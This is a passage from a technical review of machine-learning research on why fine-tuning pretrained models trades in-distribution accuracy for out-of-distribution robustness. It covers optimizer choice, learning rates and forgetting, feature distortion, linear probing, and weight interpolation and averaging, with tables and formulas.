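Here f(x) is the vector of frozen features for training image x, and g_i(h) is classifier i's score for its top-scoring class. The gradient ∇g_i(h) measures how much that score changes with each feature. For a linear classifier, it is the vector of weights for that class. The dot product of two classifiers' gradients is large when both use the same features in the same way, zero when the gradients are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The extra term therefore favors classifiers that use different features, even if ID accuracy falls somewhat.

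A further 24,000 classifiers, 24 for each combination of network, seed and training length, covered a much wider range of ID accuracies. Across this range, it became obvious that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. For some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell. The pattern was not equally clear for every network, and some combinations of ID and OOD accuracy had almost no classifiers.

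### How pooling can hide a falling trend

Wenzel and colleagues had found no dataset pair, among 172, in which out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. They showed how it could happen by plotting all ten networks together, using only the classifiers trained in the ordinary way for ten epochs. The falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical line like those in Wenzel and colleagues' survey.

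Differences between networks can hide a decline in OOD accuracy during fine-tuning. Suppose, as an invented example, that training for ten epochs instead of one raises ID accuracy from 96.8% to 97.4% on both network A and network B, while OOD accuracy falls from 72% to 71% on A and from 84% to 83% on B. A plot of only the ten-epoch classifiers would have two points with the same ID accuracy, one at 71% OOD accuracy and the other at 83%, so it wouldn't show the decline. Even if the plot included every epoch, the 12-point difference between the networks would make the one-point decline hard to see.

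This shows that a survey can miss a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the survey by Wenzel and colleagues missed one. A fixed training length can't be the reason if it did, because they varied the number of epochs. Pooling is a more plausible reason, since they plotted nine architectures together. Replotting their models separately for each architecture would test this more directly.

Choosing models by ID accuracy before plotting them has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticize a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy, obtained 98% to 99% with all of them, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. A correlation would have been hard to detect over such a narrow range of ID accuracy.

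### How large the Camelyon17 trade-off is

Among ordinarily trained classifiers, the trade-off is small. In close-up plots for a second unfamiliar hospital, the classifiers from each network fall within a range of about two points on both axes. OOD accuracy ranges from 79% to 81% for one network and from 87% to 89% for another. Choosing the number of epochs by validation accuracy would therefore lower OOD accuracy at that hospital by at most about two points, while the choice of network could lower it by eight.

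The larger trade-off depends on the diversity loss. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 and the group size to 24 because these values gave a wide range of ID accuracies, and few developers would train a tumour detector this way. But the loss uses no OOD data, so it could not have fitted the classifiers to the test hospital. The experiment is good evidence that the frozen features can support a classifier with higher OOD and lower ID accuracy than ordinary training produces. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training trades one accuracy for the other.

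The trade-off applies to linear classifiers on one set of features, so it does not establish a limit for the task. Other features can improve both ID and OOD accuracy, and Teney and colleagues point out that methods with added knowledge of the task exceed the highest ID and OOD accuracies in their experiments.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues released the first version of the paper in 2022, covering only Camelyon17. The 2023 version adds five datasets and reports inverse correlations on four of them, without using the diversity loss. The researchers trained standard models with ten seeds and tested them after every epoch. On most datasets, they also tried variants such as balancing the classes or groups in the training data.

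| Dataset and task | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv, assign abstracts to subject categories | Accuracy in another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds, tell waterbirds from landbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off with linear probing and full fine-tuning |
| CivilComments, detect toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, minimal with linear probing |
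| WildTime-Yearbook, classify portraits as male or female | Average and worst-group accuracy in another period | Mostly rising, small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC, predict hospital readmission | Ranking score (AUROC) in another period | Mostly rising |

MIMIC is presumably the fifth dataset, the one without an inverse correlation. The evidence is less uniform than the count of four out of five suggests, because the trend in Yearbook is also mostly rising.

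WildTime-arXiv is the best example of a trade-off under a natural shift. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small BERT model, to classify abstracts into 172 categories. The ID and OOD abstracts came from different periods. ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions across seeds and epochs of the same method, and between methods. Part of the difference between methods may come from changes in how common each category was between the periods. A model that has learned the old proportions gains accuracy on data from the old period, but may lose some when the proportions change.

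Waterbirds is weaker evidence about natural shifts because it is synthetic, with backgrounds that match the type of bird in most training images but not most test images. Its OOD and ID scores are also calculated differently. The OOD score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, while the ID score is an average.

Average and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions even on the same test set. Suppose a model improves from 95% to 98% on a group that makes up 95% of the examples, and falls from 70% to 60% on the rest. Its average accuracy rises from 93.8% to 96.1%, while its worst-group accuracy falls by ten points. That loss matters for the smaller group, but it doesn't show that average accuracy would fall at a new hospital or in a later year. CivilComments has the same problem, so WildTime-arXiv is the only one of the five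 with a clear trade-off in ordinary accuracy under a natural shift.

The plots also mark the epoch with the best ID accuracy and the epoch with the best OOD accuracy in each run. Comparing these two epochs can exaggerate a trade-off. By definition, OOD accuracy at the best ID epoch cannot exceed OOD accuracy at the best OOD epoch, and ID accuracy at the best OOD epoch cannot exceed ID accuracy at the best ID epoch. Even if both accuracies had levelled off and were fluctuating at random, the marked epochs would still appear to show a trade-off.

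Teney and colleagues list further examples from other papers, including three language-inference benchmarks on which methods with higher ID accuracy did worse under distribution shift. They also include the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, but those models vary in OOD accuracy at nearly equal ID accuracy, rather than trading one for the other.

### Adaptive and non-adaptive optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients, which show how the loss responds to each weight, into changes in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate η for every weight. If g is the gradient for a weight θ, each step is

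θ ← θ − ηg.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the step separately for each weight:

θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε).

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. A weight whose gradients are always large therefore moves less than it would under SGD with a comparable learning rate. SGD often includes momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, but momentum does not make it adaptive.

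Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared three non-adaptive optimizers with two adaptive ones, Adam and RMSProp. They trained more than 20,000 models on 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, and used an automatic search to tune the hyperparameters for ID validation accuracy. They trained some models from scratch, including those for the Backgrounds Challenge. The table gives each optimizer family's best OOD accuracy on seven of the 12 combinations.

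| Task | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| DomainNet | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| Backgrounds Challenge, photographs with swapped backgrounds | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS, with a ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| VLCS | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Rotated MNIST, handwritten digits turned by various angles | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST, with a small convolutional network | 40.6% | 89.3% |

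The non-adaptive family did better on 10 of the 12 tasks, but several of these leads are very small. The comparison also favored it on nine tasks, where its score was the best of three optimizers and the adaptive family's was the best of two. All of these scores come from models chosen by their OOD accuracy, and a developer without OOD data could not choose models this way.

Naganuma and colleagues also compared models with similar ID accuracy. Among models with high ID accuracy, SGD with momentum had higher OOD accuracy than Adam on 11 of the 12 tasks. However, the matching was loose, because they divided ID accuracy into ranges ten percentage points wide and averaged OOD accuracy within each one. Two optimizers in the same range could have average ID accuracies of 92% and 97%, and their OOD accuracies would then differ even if both optimizers followed the same rising line relating OOD to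 ID accuracy.

The large gap on CivilComments is harder to dismiss because both optimizer families had similarly high ID accuracy there. But the OOD score is worst-group accuracy, which is again stricter than an average, so the gap mostly shows that models trained with Adam did much worse on at least one group of comments.

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label one way in training and the opposite way in the test. Naganuma and colleagues explain their result on it by saying that the non-adaptive optimizers learned the colour rule and did worse than chance under shift, while the adaptive ones memorized the training images and so partly avoided the rule. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they had flipped 15% of the labels at random, and a model that read only the shapes could not score much above 85%. The winning model scored 89.3%, so it must have used colour in the direction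 that suited the test set, and choosing models by their test accuracy would favour such a model.

The shape of the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy also varied between datasets. On DomainNet, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy on the probit scale. On PACS and most of the other image datasets with several styles or sources, OOD accuracy rose faster at the highest ID accuracies, so the last improvements in validation accuracy helped most under shift. On CivilComments, OOD accuracy levelled off, and further tuning brought little benefit under shift.

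### SGD and AdamW on pretrained vision models

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, reached nearly the opposite ranking. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets, using both SGD with momentum and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. They tried six learning rates for each optimizer and used in-distribution validation accuracy to choose the rate and the stopping point. AdamW averaged 91.5% accuracy in distribution and 76.0% out of distribution, compared with 90.3% and 72.0% for SGD.

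These averages do not control for ID accuracy, which differed greatly between optimizers on some datasets. On DomainNet, the larger of two CLIP networks had lower ID and OOD accuracy with SGD (84.3% and 60.8%) than with AdamW (96.9% and 93.8%). Camelyon17 gives a closer comparison because every network had between 99.4% and 99.7% ID accuracy with either optimizer.

| Pretrained network | ID, SGD | ID, AdamW | OOD, SGD | OOD, AdamW | OOD, SGD with first layer frozen |
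|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 86.8% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 83.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 92.6% | 87.9% | 93.7% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 86.9% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 99.4% | 99.7% | 83.0% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 95.5% |

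When ID accuracy is this close to 100%, a gain of a few tenths of a point can correspond to a much larger gain in OOD accuracy. ConvNeXt's ID accuracy rose from 99.4% to 99.7%, which halved its error rate. If ID and OOD accuracy followed a line with a slope of one on the logit scale, that gain would raise OOD accuracy from 83% to about 91%, slightly more than AdamW achieved. The same calculation for the smaller CLIP network gives about 89%, well below the observed 95.7%. The optimizer therefore changed the CLIP network's OOD accuracy by more than the change in ID accuracy can explain, but the change in ID accuracy may fully explain ConvNeXt's improvement.

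Kumar and colleagues repeated the runs three times for the smaller CLIP network. The 90% confidence intervals on Camelyon17 were about one point either way for SGD and less than half a point for AdamW, so the gap of nearly nine points is not due to the seed. They did not have the resources to repeat the runs for the other networks. SGD's 4.7-point advantage on the supervised transformer could be chance, given how much seeds affected Camelyon17 results in earlier work. The repeats also showed that SGD was unstable on DomainNet, where the interval for OOD accuracy was 18 points either way.

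To explain the differences, Kumar and colleagues measured the gradient in each layer before fine-tuning. In the vision transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer, which turns patches of the image into internal features, had much larger gradients than the rest. SGD therefore either changes this layer a lot or needs a learning rate that is too low for the other layers. AdamW avoids this problem by dividing its updates by the size of the gradients.

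They tested this by freezing the first layer, less than 1% of the weights in a transformer, and using SGD on the rest. Average OOD accuracy rose to 76.7%, slightly above AdamW. Freezing the same layer under AdamW gave 76.5%, a much smaller change, as expected if the explanation is right. The two BiT networks fit the explanation less well, because their first layers did not have unusually large gradients, yet freezing them raised OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 by five or six points. In these convolutional networks, the frozen part also included the first stage after the input layer, so freezing may have helped for another reason.

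The optimizer used in pretraining seems to determine whether the first layer has large gradients during fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet architecture once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the AdamW-pretrained model had large first-layer gradients, and fine-tuning it with SGD gave worse OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning with SGD worked well on the SGD-pretrained model.

This could explain part of the disagreement with Naganuma and colleagues, who relied heavily on ResNet-50, since the two optimizers performed about equally on Kumar and colleagues' BiT ResNets. It does not explain why momentum SGD did better on text or why it led by half a point with a vision transformer on PACS. Neither family of optimizers is reliably more robust, and a comparison on one pretrained network may not hold for another.

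### Learning rate and longer pretraining in language models

Experiments on language models often use "OOD" to mean other tasks, such as answering science questions after training to follow instructions, so the reported drops in OOD scores mostly show that the model forgot other abilities.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examines how the length of pretraining affects fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, and trained each to follow instructions, using the learning rate that gave that checkpoint the best ID score. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, the ID test, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions.

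Both scores fell here, so this was not a trade-off. When Springer and colleagues instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, the ID score kept improving with longer pretraining, but the loss of other abilities grew. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the longer-pretrained checkpoints scored worse after fine-tuning. The researchers did not see the problem in a model with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

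The OLMo checkpoints also differed in their pretraining learning rate, which declines over a run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, mainly with 30 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on held-out fine-tuning data and on general web text.

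At any fixed fine-tuning learning rate, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Higher rates worsened this effect but, up to a point, improved ID perplexity, so lowering the rate to protect general ability could worsen ID performance. Even when the researchers tuned the rate for ID perplexity, web-text perplexity eventually got worse with longer pretraining on four of the six tasks. On three of those four (mathematics, code and a film-review task), ID perplexity did not worsen in the same way.

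Springer and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it stays the same, in-distribution performance and general ability both eventually decline. If it falls slowly, in-distribution performance can improve while general ability declines. If it falls quickly, both can improve.

### Comparing learning rates at equal loss

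Springer and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the best ID score, so they did not compare rates at equal ID performance. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) came closer to that comparison in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four one-billion-weight models to follow instructions and tested them throughout training. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lower average scores on six tests of general ability. However, models with equal training loss can still differ in accuracy on held-out instructions, and the researchers did not report that accuracy in their main results.

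Their explanation is that a step moves the model's internal features away from the pretrained ones in proportion to its length, but each extra bit of length reduces the loss by less. For example, if a step of length α moves the features by α and lowers the loss by α − α²/2, a step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The long step moves the features 1.8 times as far per unit of loss removed, so reaching the same loss in long steps disturbs the pretrained features more.

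Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the effect of pretraining in a similar way. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small vector Δ, the increase in pretraining loss is approximately

½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, and a model in a sharply curved region suffers more from the same change. This assumes that the pretrained model is near a minimum and that the change is small, which may not hold at high learning rates.

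To reduce the curvature, Watts and colleagues used a method that seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They compared the fine-tuned models at equal loss on held-out fine-tuning data, which is a better match than equal training loss. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-weight model on code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 instead of 0.5. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final learning-rate decay in pretraining also reduced forgetting, even where they made the pretrained model worse.

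Rofin and colleagues propose that the decline of the learning rate during pretraining, rather than the amount of pretraining text, makes models fragile. In SmolLM3, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting increased suddenly when the rate began to fall. This timing supports their explanation, but they acknowledge that it does not prove causation. The strongest version of the explanation is hard to reconcile with the results from Springer and colleagues' small models. The learning rate fell to zero in all of these models, but those with more pretraining still forgot more.

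Later sweeps suggest that no single learning rate is safe for every model. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that higher rates could improve Llama-3.1-8B on a new task but substantially reduced its performance on earlier ones.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* also reports results from 34 configurations per task on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Losses on different earlier abilities were highly correlated, so a configuration that damaged one ability tended to damage the others.

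*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) finds that the learning rate affected both how much a model forgot and which abilities it lost, and that these effects varied by model and new task. Some updates damaged earlier abilities without improving the new task. In those cases, a lower learning rate would not have reduced performance on the new task.

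## Changes to fine-tuning that test what causes the loss of robustness

Changing the learning rate or optimizer can change OOD accuracy without showing why, because it alters many parts of training at once. A change that removes one suspected cause and little else is a better test. If OOD accuracy then recovers, this supports the explanation, and if it doesn't, something else must contribute to the loss.

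### How a random head could distort features

Full fine-tuning usually starts with good features and a random head, so the model's first errors are large. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that training reduces these errors partly by changing the features, in ways that suit only the training data. They call this feature distortion. (The first author also led the later comparison of SGD and AdamW.)

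They analyse a network with two linear layers, f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B computes the features and the vector v is the head. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y the correct outputs. The gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Each row of this gradient is a combination of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, and training never changes Bu, the features of u. Training therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of orthogonal directions, even though the same head is applied to both.

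Suppose the correct output is 3x₁ + 4x₂, but only x₁ varies in the training data. Pretraining has already found the ideal feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so the head only has to multiply it by 5. Linear probing learns this factor from x₁ alone, since 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the same factor gives the correct coefficient for x₂.

Full fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and adjusts both v and the feature's first coefficient, b. With very small steps, v² and b² grow by equal amounts, so v² − b² keeps its initial value of −0.36. Training ends when vb = 3, at about v = 1.68 and b = 1.78. The feature's coefficient on x₂ is still 0.8, so the model computes 3x₁ + 1.34x₂. It fits the training data perfectly but is badly wrong on inputs with a large x₂.

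For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the OOD error of full fine-tuning at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w\* contains the correct weights for the inputs, and σ_min(Σ) is positive when the OOD data vary in every direction. The cosine measures how far the pretrained features extend outside the training data. The term φ measures the mismatch between the starting head v₀ and the ideal head v\*, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. With good features and a poor starting head, the lower limit on the error stays above zero throughout training, so early stopping cannot remove the error. With poor features, ε can make the limit negative, in which case it does not rule out zero error.

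The analysis suggests a remedy: train the head by linear probing, then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v then starts at 5 and the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works only for perfect pretrained features, where probing alone is enough. For imperfect features, the evidence comes from experiments.

### Ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts. They chose the settings by ID validation accuracy and averaged three runs, except on ImageNet, where they ran each setting once. The table shows OOD accuracy. The last four figures for the combined method come from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), which lists them for comparison.

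| Training data and OOD test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10 photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 kinds of object | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17, new subtypes of 17 kinds of animal | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet sketches, tested on other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
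| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 27.8% | 45.7% | 49.1% |

Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in distribution (ID) and 59.3% out of distribution (OOD), compared with 82.9% and 66.2% for linear probing. Full fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy only on the two re-created test sets, whose images closely resemble the training data. Without DomainNet, linear probing's average OOD lead shrinks from 6.9 to 5.0 points. On DomainNet, linear probing was more accurate both ID and OOD. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small for full fine-tuning.

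Probing followed by fine-tuning averaged 85.7% accuracy in distribution and 68.9% out of distribution. Its out-of-distribution accuracy was 9.6 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, and its in-distribution accuracy was nearly the same. Both methods train every weight on the same data, and on ImageNet they used the same amount of compute, so the result is good evidence that the head's starting point matters. But the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, so some of the gain could come from the different rates.

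They also used OOD accuracy to choose the learning rate and stopping point. Full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, while linear probing rose to 67.1%, so stopping too late was not the main problem. With a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy than linear probing (71% against 66%), as expected if probing's advantage depends on good features.

Measurements of the features fit the theory less closely. In the linear theory, the harm comes from features that do not move at all, but on Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images 89% as far as those of ID images (0.0167 versus 0.0188 on average). Starting from a probed head reduced both movements almost twentyfold. These results support a link between smaller feature changes and better OOD accuracy, but only weakly support the idea that ID and OOD features drift apart.

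### A study with the opposite ranking

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned it on one DomainNet style at a time, and tested it on the others. OOD robustness was lowest with linear probing (61%) and highest with full fine-tuning (73%). They also tested five methods that train a small share of the weights or add small trainable parts, such as LoRA, which adds the product of two much smaller matrices to each chosen weight matrix. These five gave broadly similar results under shift.

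The trade-off in the paper's title concerns adversarial images. Li and colleagues found no such trade-off in the OOD tests, where robustness levelled off early and then declined slightly along with ID accuracy.

They describe OOD robustness as the ability to generalize across domains and report its peak in each run. The figures are hard to interpret as plain accuracy. Models trained on infographics averaged 73%, but Wenzel and colleagues found that such models classified almost no quick drawings correctly. If 73% were the average accuracy on the other five styles, the four besides quick drawings would have to average about 91%. The percentages should therefore not be compared directly with those of Kumar and colleagues, although the opposite ranking still needs an explanation.

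Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference between the two studies. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probing and full fine-tuning on DomainNet with two vision transformers of the same size. After training on photographs, the network pretrained on ImageNet-21k had 49.0% OOD accuracy with linear probing and 55.1% with full fine-tuning. The CLIP network did better with linear probing (62.2%) than with full fine-tuning (60.2%). In the ImageNet-21k comparison, full fine-tuning had the advantage of starting from a probed head. Even so, the results fit the theory's condition that linear probing does better only when the pretrained features already suit the shifted data. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but the advantage of linear probing is less general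 than the ten-shift averages suggest.

### When the head is good from the start

Another way to test whether a random head causes the loss of robustness is to fine-tune CLIP starting from its zero-shot head, which the text encoder builds from the class names. If a random head were the only cause, this should lead to little loss of robustness.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model this way. The last two rows of the table are for models made by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

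| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the head fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Halfway between the zero-shot and head-only models | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Halfway between the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning still lost 4.8 points of OOD accuracy, so the loss does not require a random head. Adding a probing stage also helps much less in this setting. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) reports that it raised a smaller CLIP model's average OOD accuracy from 53.7% to 55.5%, still below the zero-shot model's 58.4%. Fine-tuning after probing used one-third the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning, which could explain even that gain. On DomainNet, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found slightly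 lower OOD accuracy with the probing stage (60.0%) than without it (61.5%).

The loss does not require changes to the features either. Training only CLIP's head lowered OOD accuracy by 0.8 points in Wortsman and colleagues' experiment, 3.2 points in Zhu and colleagues' and 7.7 points on DomainNet. Full fine-tuning lowered it by 4.8, 4.7 and 8.6 points. These are separate runs, so subtracting one loss from the other does not isolate the effect of the features. But in the last two cases, training a new head on frozen features was enough to produce most of the loss, and feature distortion cannot explain that part.

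### Interpolating between two sets of weights

Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT. If θ₀ holds the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned one, the new weights are

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a useless model. For the two models averaged here, the accuracy of every mixture was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of their separate accuracies, both on ImageNet and on the five shifts.

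Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models equally produced a model that was more accurate than either of them, both on ImageNet and on average under shift. High ID accuracy therefore did not require the loss of OOD accuracy that full fine-tuning caused, so that loss is not evidence of misspecification in this case.

When the zero-shot and fine-tuned models differ only in the head, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their class scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models made different mistakes, and that each tended to be more confident on the data where it did better. Suppose the zero-shot model scores the right class for a sketch 4 points above a wrong one, while the fine-tuned model scores the wrong one 1 point higher. Their average puts the right class ahead by 1.5 points, which corrects the fine-tuned model's mistake.

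Interpolation also made the results less sensitive to fine-tuning settings. Fine-tuning with two learning rates that differed tenfold gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points. Interpolation removed the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift even for the learning rate that did worse under shift. Fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared distance from the zero-shot weights did not match the best interpolated models.

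Pretrained models without a zero-shot head need a different starting point for interpolation. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes interpolating between a linear-probed network and the network obtained by fully fine-tuning it.

Results conflict on whether interpolating between zero-shot and fine-tuned weights helps on iWildCam. Wortsman and colleagues report a gain of 6.2 points under shift, although their zero-shot model scored below 30%. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that interpolating halfway lowered a fully fine-tuned model's OOD score from 36.4 to 31.1 and its ID score from 46.5 to 38.6. Their CLIP network was smaller and had a zero-shot OOD score of only 12.7, so interpolation may have hurt because the zero-shot model was too weak on the task. The studies differ in other ways too, and neither isolates the effect of zero-shot performance.

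### Different best mixtures for ID and OOD data

Zhu and colleagues tested the smaller CLIP model at eleven values of α. They mixed the weights, as in WiSE-FT, and separately mixed the class probabilities from the two complete models. The table shows ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy on five shifts.

| α | Mixed weights | Mixed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3%, 58.4% | 68.3%, 58.4% |
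| 0.3 | 78.9%, 63.3% | 78.6%, 61.8% |
| 0.4 | 80.5%, 63.5% | 81.0%, 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.7%, 63.0% | 82.2%, 60.2% |
| 0.6 | 82.4%, 61.9% | 82.1%, 58.1% |
| 0.7 | 82.5%, 60.6% | 81.8%, 56.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.5%, 58.9% | 81.6%, 55.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3%, 53.7% | 81.3%, 53.7% |

With mixed weights, both accuracies rise until α reaches 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.7, ID accuracy gains 2.0 points while OOD accuracy loses 2.9. Both fall beyond 0.8. The two accuracies therefore trade off only in the middle of the path, and the fully fine-tuned model lies well past that range. Training did not follow this straight path, so the table does not show that stopping earlier would have produced the same accuracies.

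With mixed outputs, ID accuracy peaks at 0.5 and OOD accuracy at 0.3. Choosing the best value for one costs 3.6 points of ID accuracy or 1.6 points of OOD accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suspected that this conflict came from using the same mixture for every image. They collected the training images that the fine-tuned model classified correctly and the zero-shot model did not. For each test image, they then measured the distance d between its features and this collection, and gave the fine-tuned model the weight

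ω = 1 / (1 + e^((d − a)/b)).

The method relies more on the fine-tuned model for test images close to the collection, and it sets the constants a and b using ID validation accuracy. It reached 82.3% ID and 61.8% OOD accuracy, matching or exceeding the best ID and best OOD accuracy of fixed output mixtures. Since varying the mixture by image avoids the conflict between those two peaks, the conflict came from keeping the mixture fixed.

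Zhu and colleagues' method is a smaller practical advance than it seems, because ordinary weight interpolation at α = 0.6 gave 82.4% and 61.9% without running two models. Their method did better than the interpolated model they compared it with partly because they had chosen that model's α by ID validation accuracy, which gave a value too high for the shifted data.

### Averaging several runs

A model soup is the average of the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. If fine-tuned models lose OOD accuracy because of errors peculiar to each run, averaging should cancel much of the loss. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues use a formula from earlier work for the expected OOD error of an average of M models:

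error ≈ bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M + locality.

Averaging reduces the variance, the part of the error that differs from run to run, but not the bias. Errors that the runs share remain in the covariance term. The locality term grows as the individual models get farther from their average, because averaging weights works well only for models that are close together.

They tested this with CLIP on DomainNet, training on one of four styles and testing on the other three. Averaged across the four training styles, OOD accuracy was 70.1% for the zero-shot model, 61.5% after full fine-tuning and 65.0% for a soup of five fully fine-tuned models. The soup therefore recovered 3.5 of the 8.6 points lost. Averaging the weights along a single run gave only 61.6%, presumably because successive versions of one model make similar errors. By contrast, in Wortsman and colleagues' ImageNet experiments,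 a moving average over a run could match the best interpolated models.

The paper's own method, GMixout, trains a random tenth of the weights for a fixed number of steps and holds the rest at reference values. It then moves the reference values halfway towards the newly trained ones, picks another random tenth, and repeats. GMixout extends Mixout, an earlier method that always returns weights to their pretrained values and picks a new random set of weights at every step. GMixout averaged 72.6% accuracy out of distribution, 2.5 points above the zero-shot model.

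The table gives ID and OOD accuracy for two of the training styles, including a fully fine-tuned model interpolated halfway back to the zero-shot weights.

| Method | Photographs, ID then OOD | Sketches, ID then OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 86.1%, 65.8% | 65.4%, 72.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 91.6%, 60.2% | 80.7%, 62.4% |
| Soup of five models | 92.4%, 64.3% | 81.9%, 65.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, halfway back | 92.0%, 68.9% | 80.4%, 75.2% |
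| LoRA | 90.9%, 66.5% | 76.9%, 71.0% |
| GMixout | 91.0%, 68.3% | 77.0%, 75.3% |

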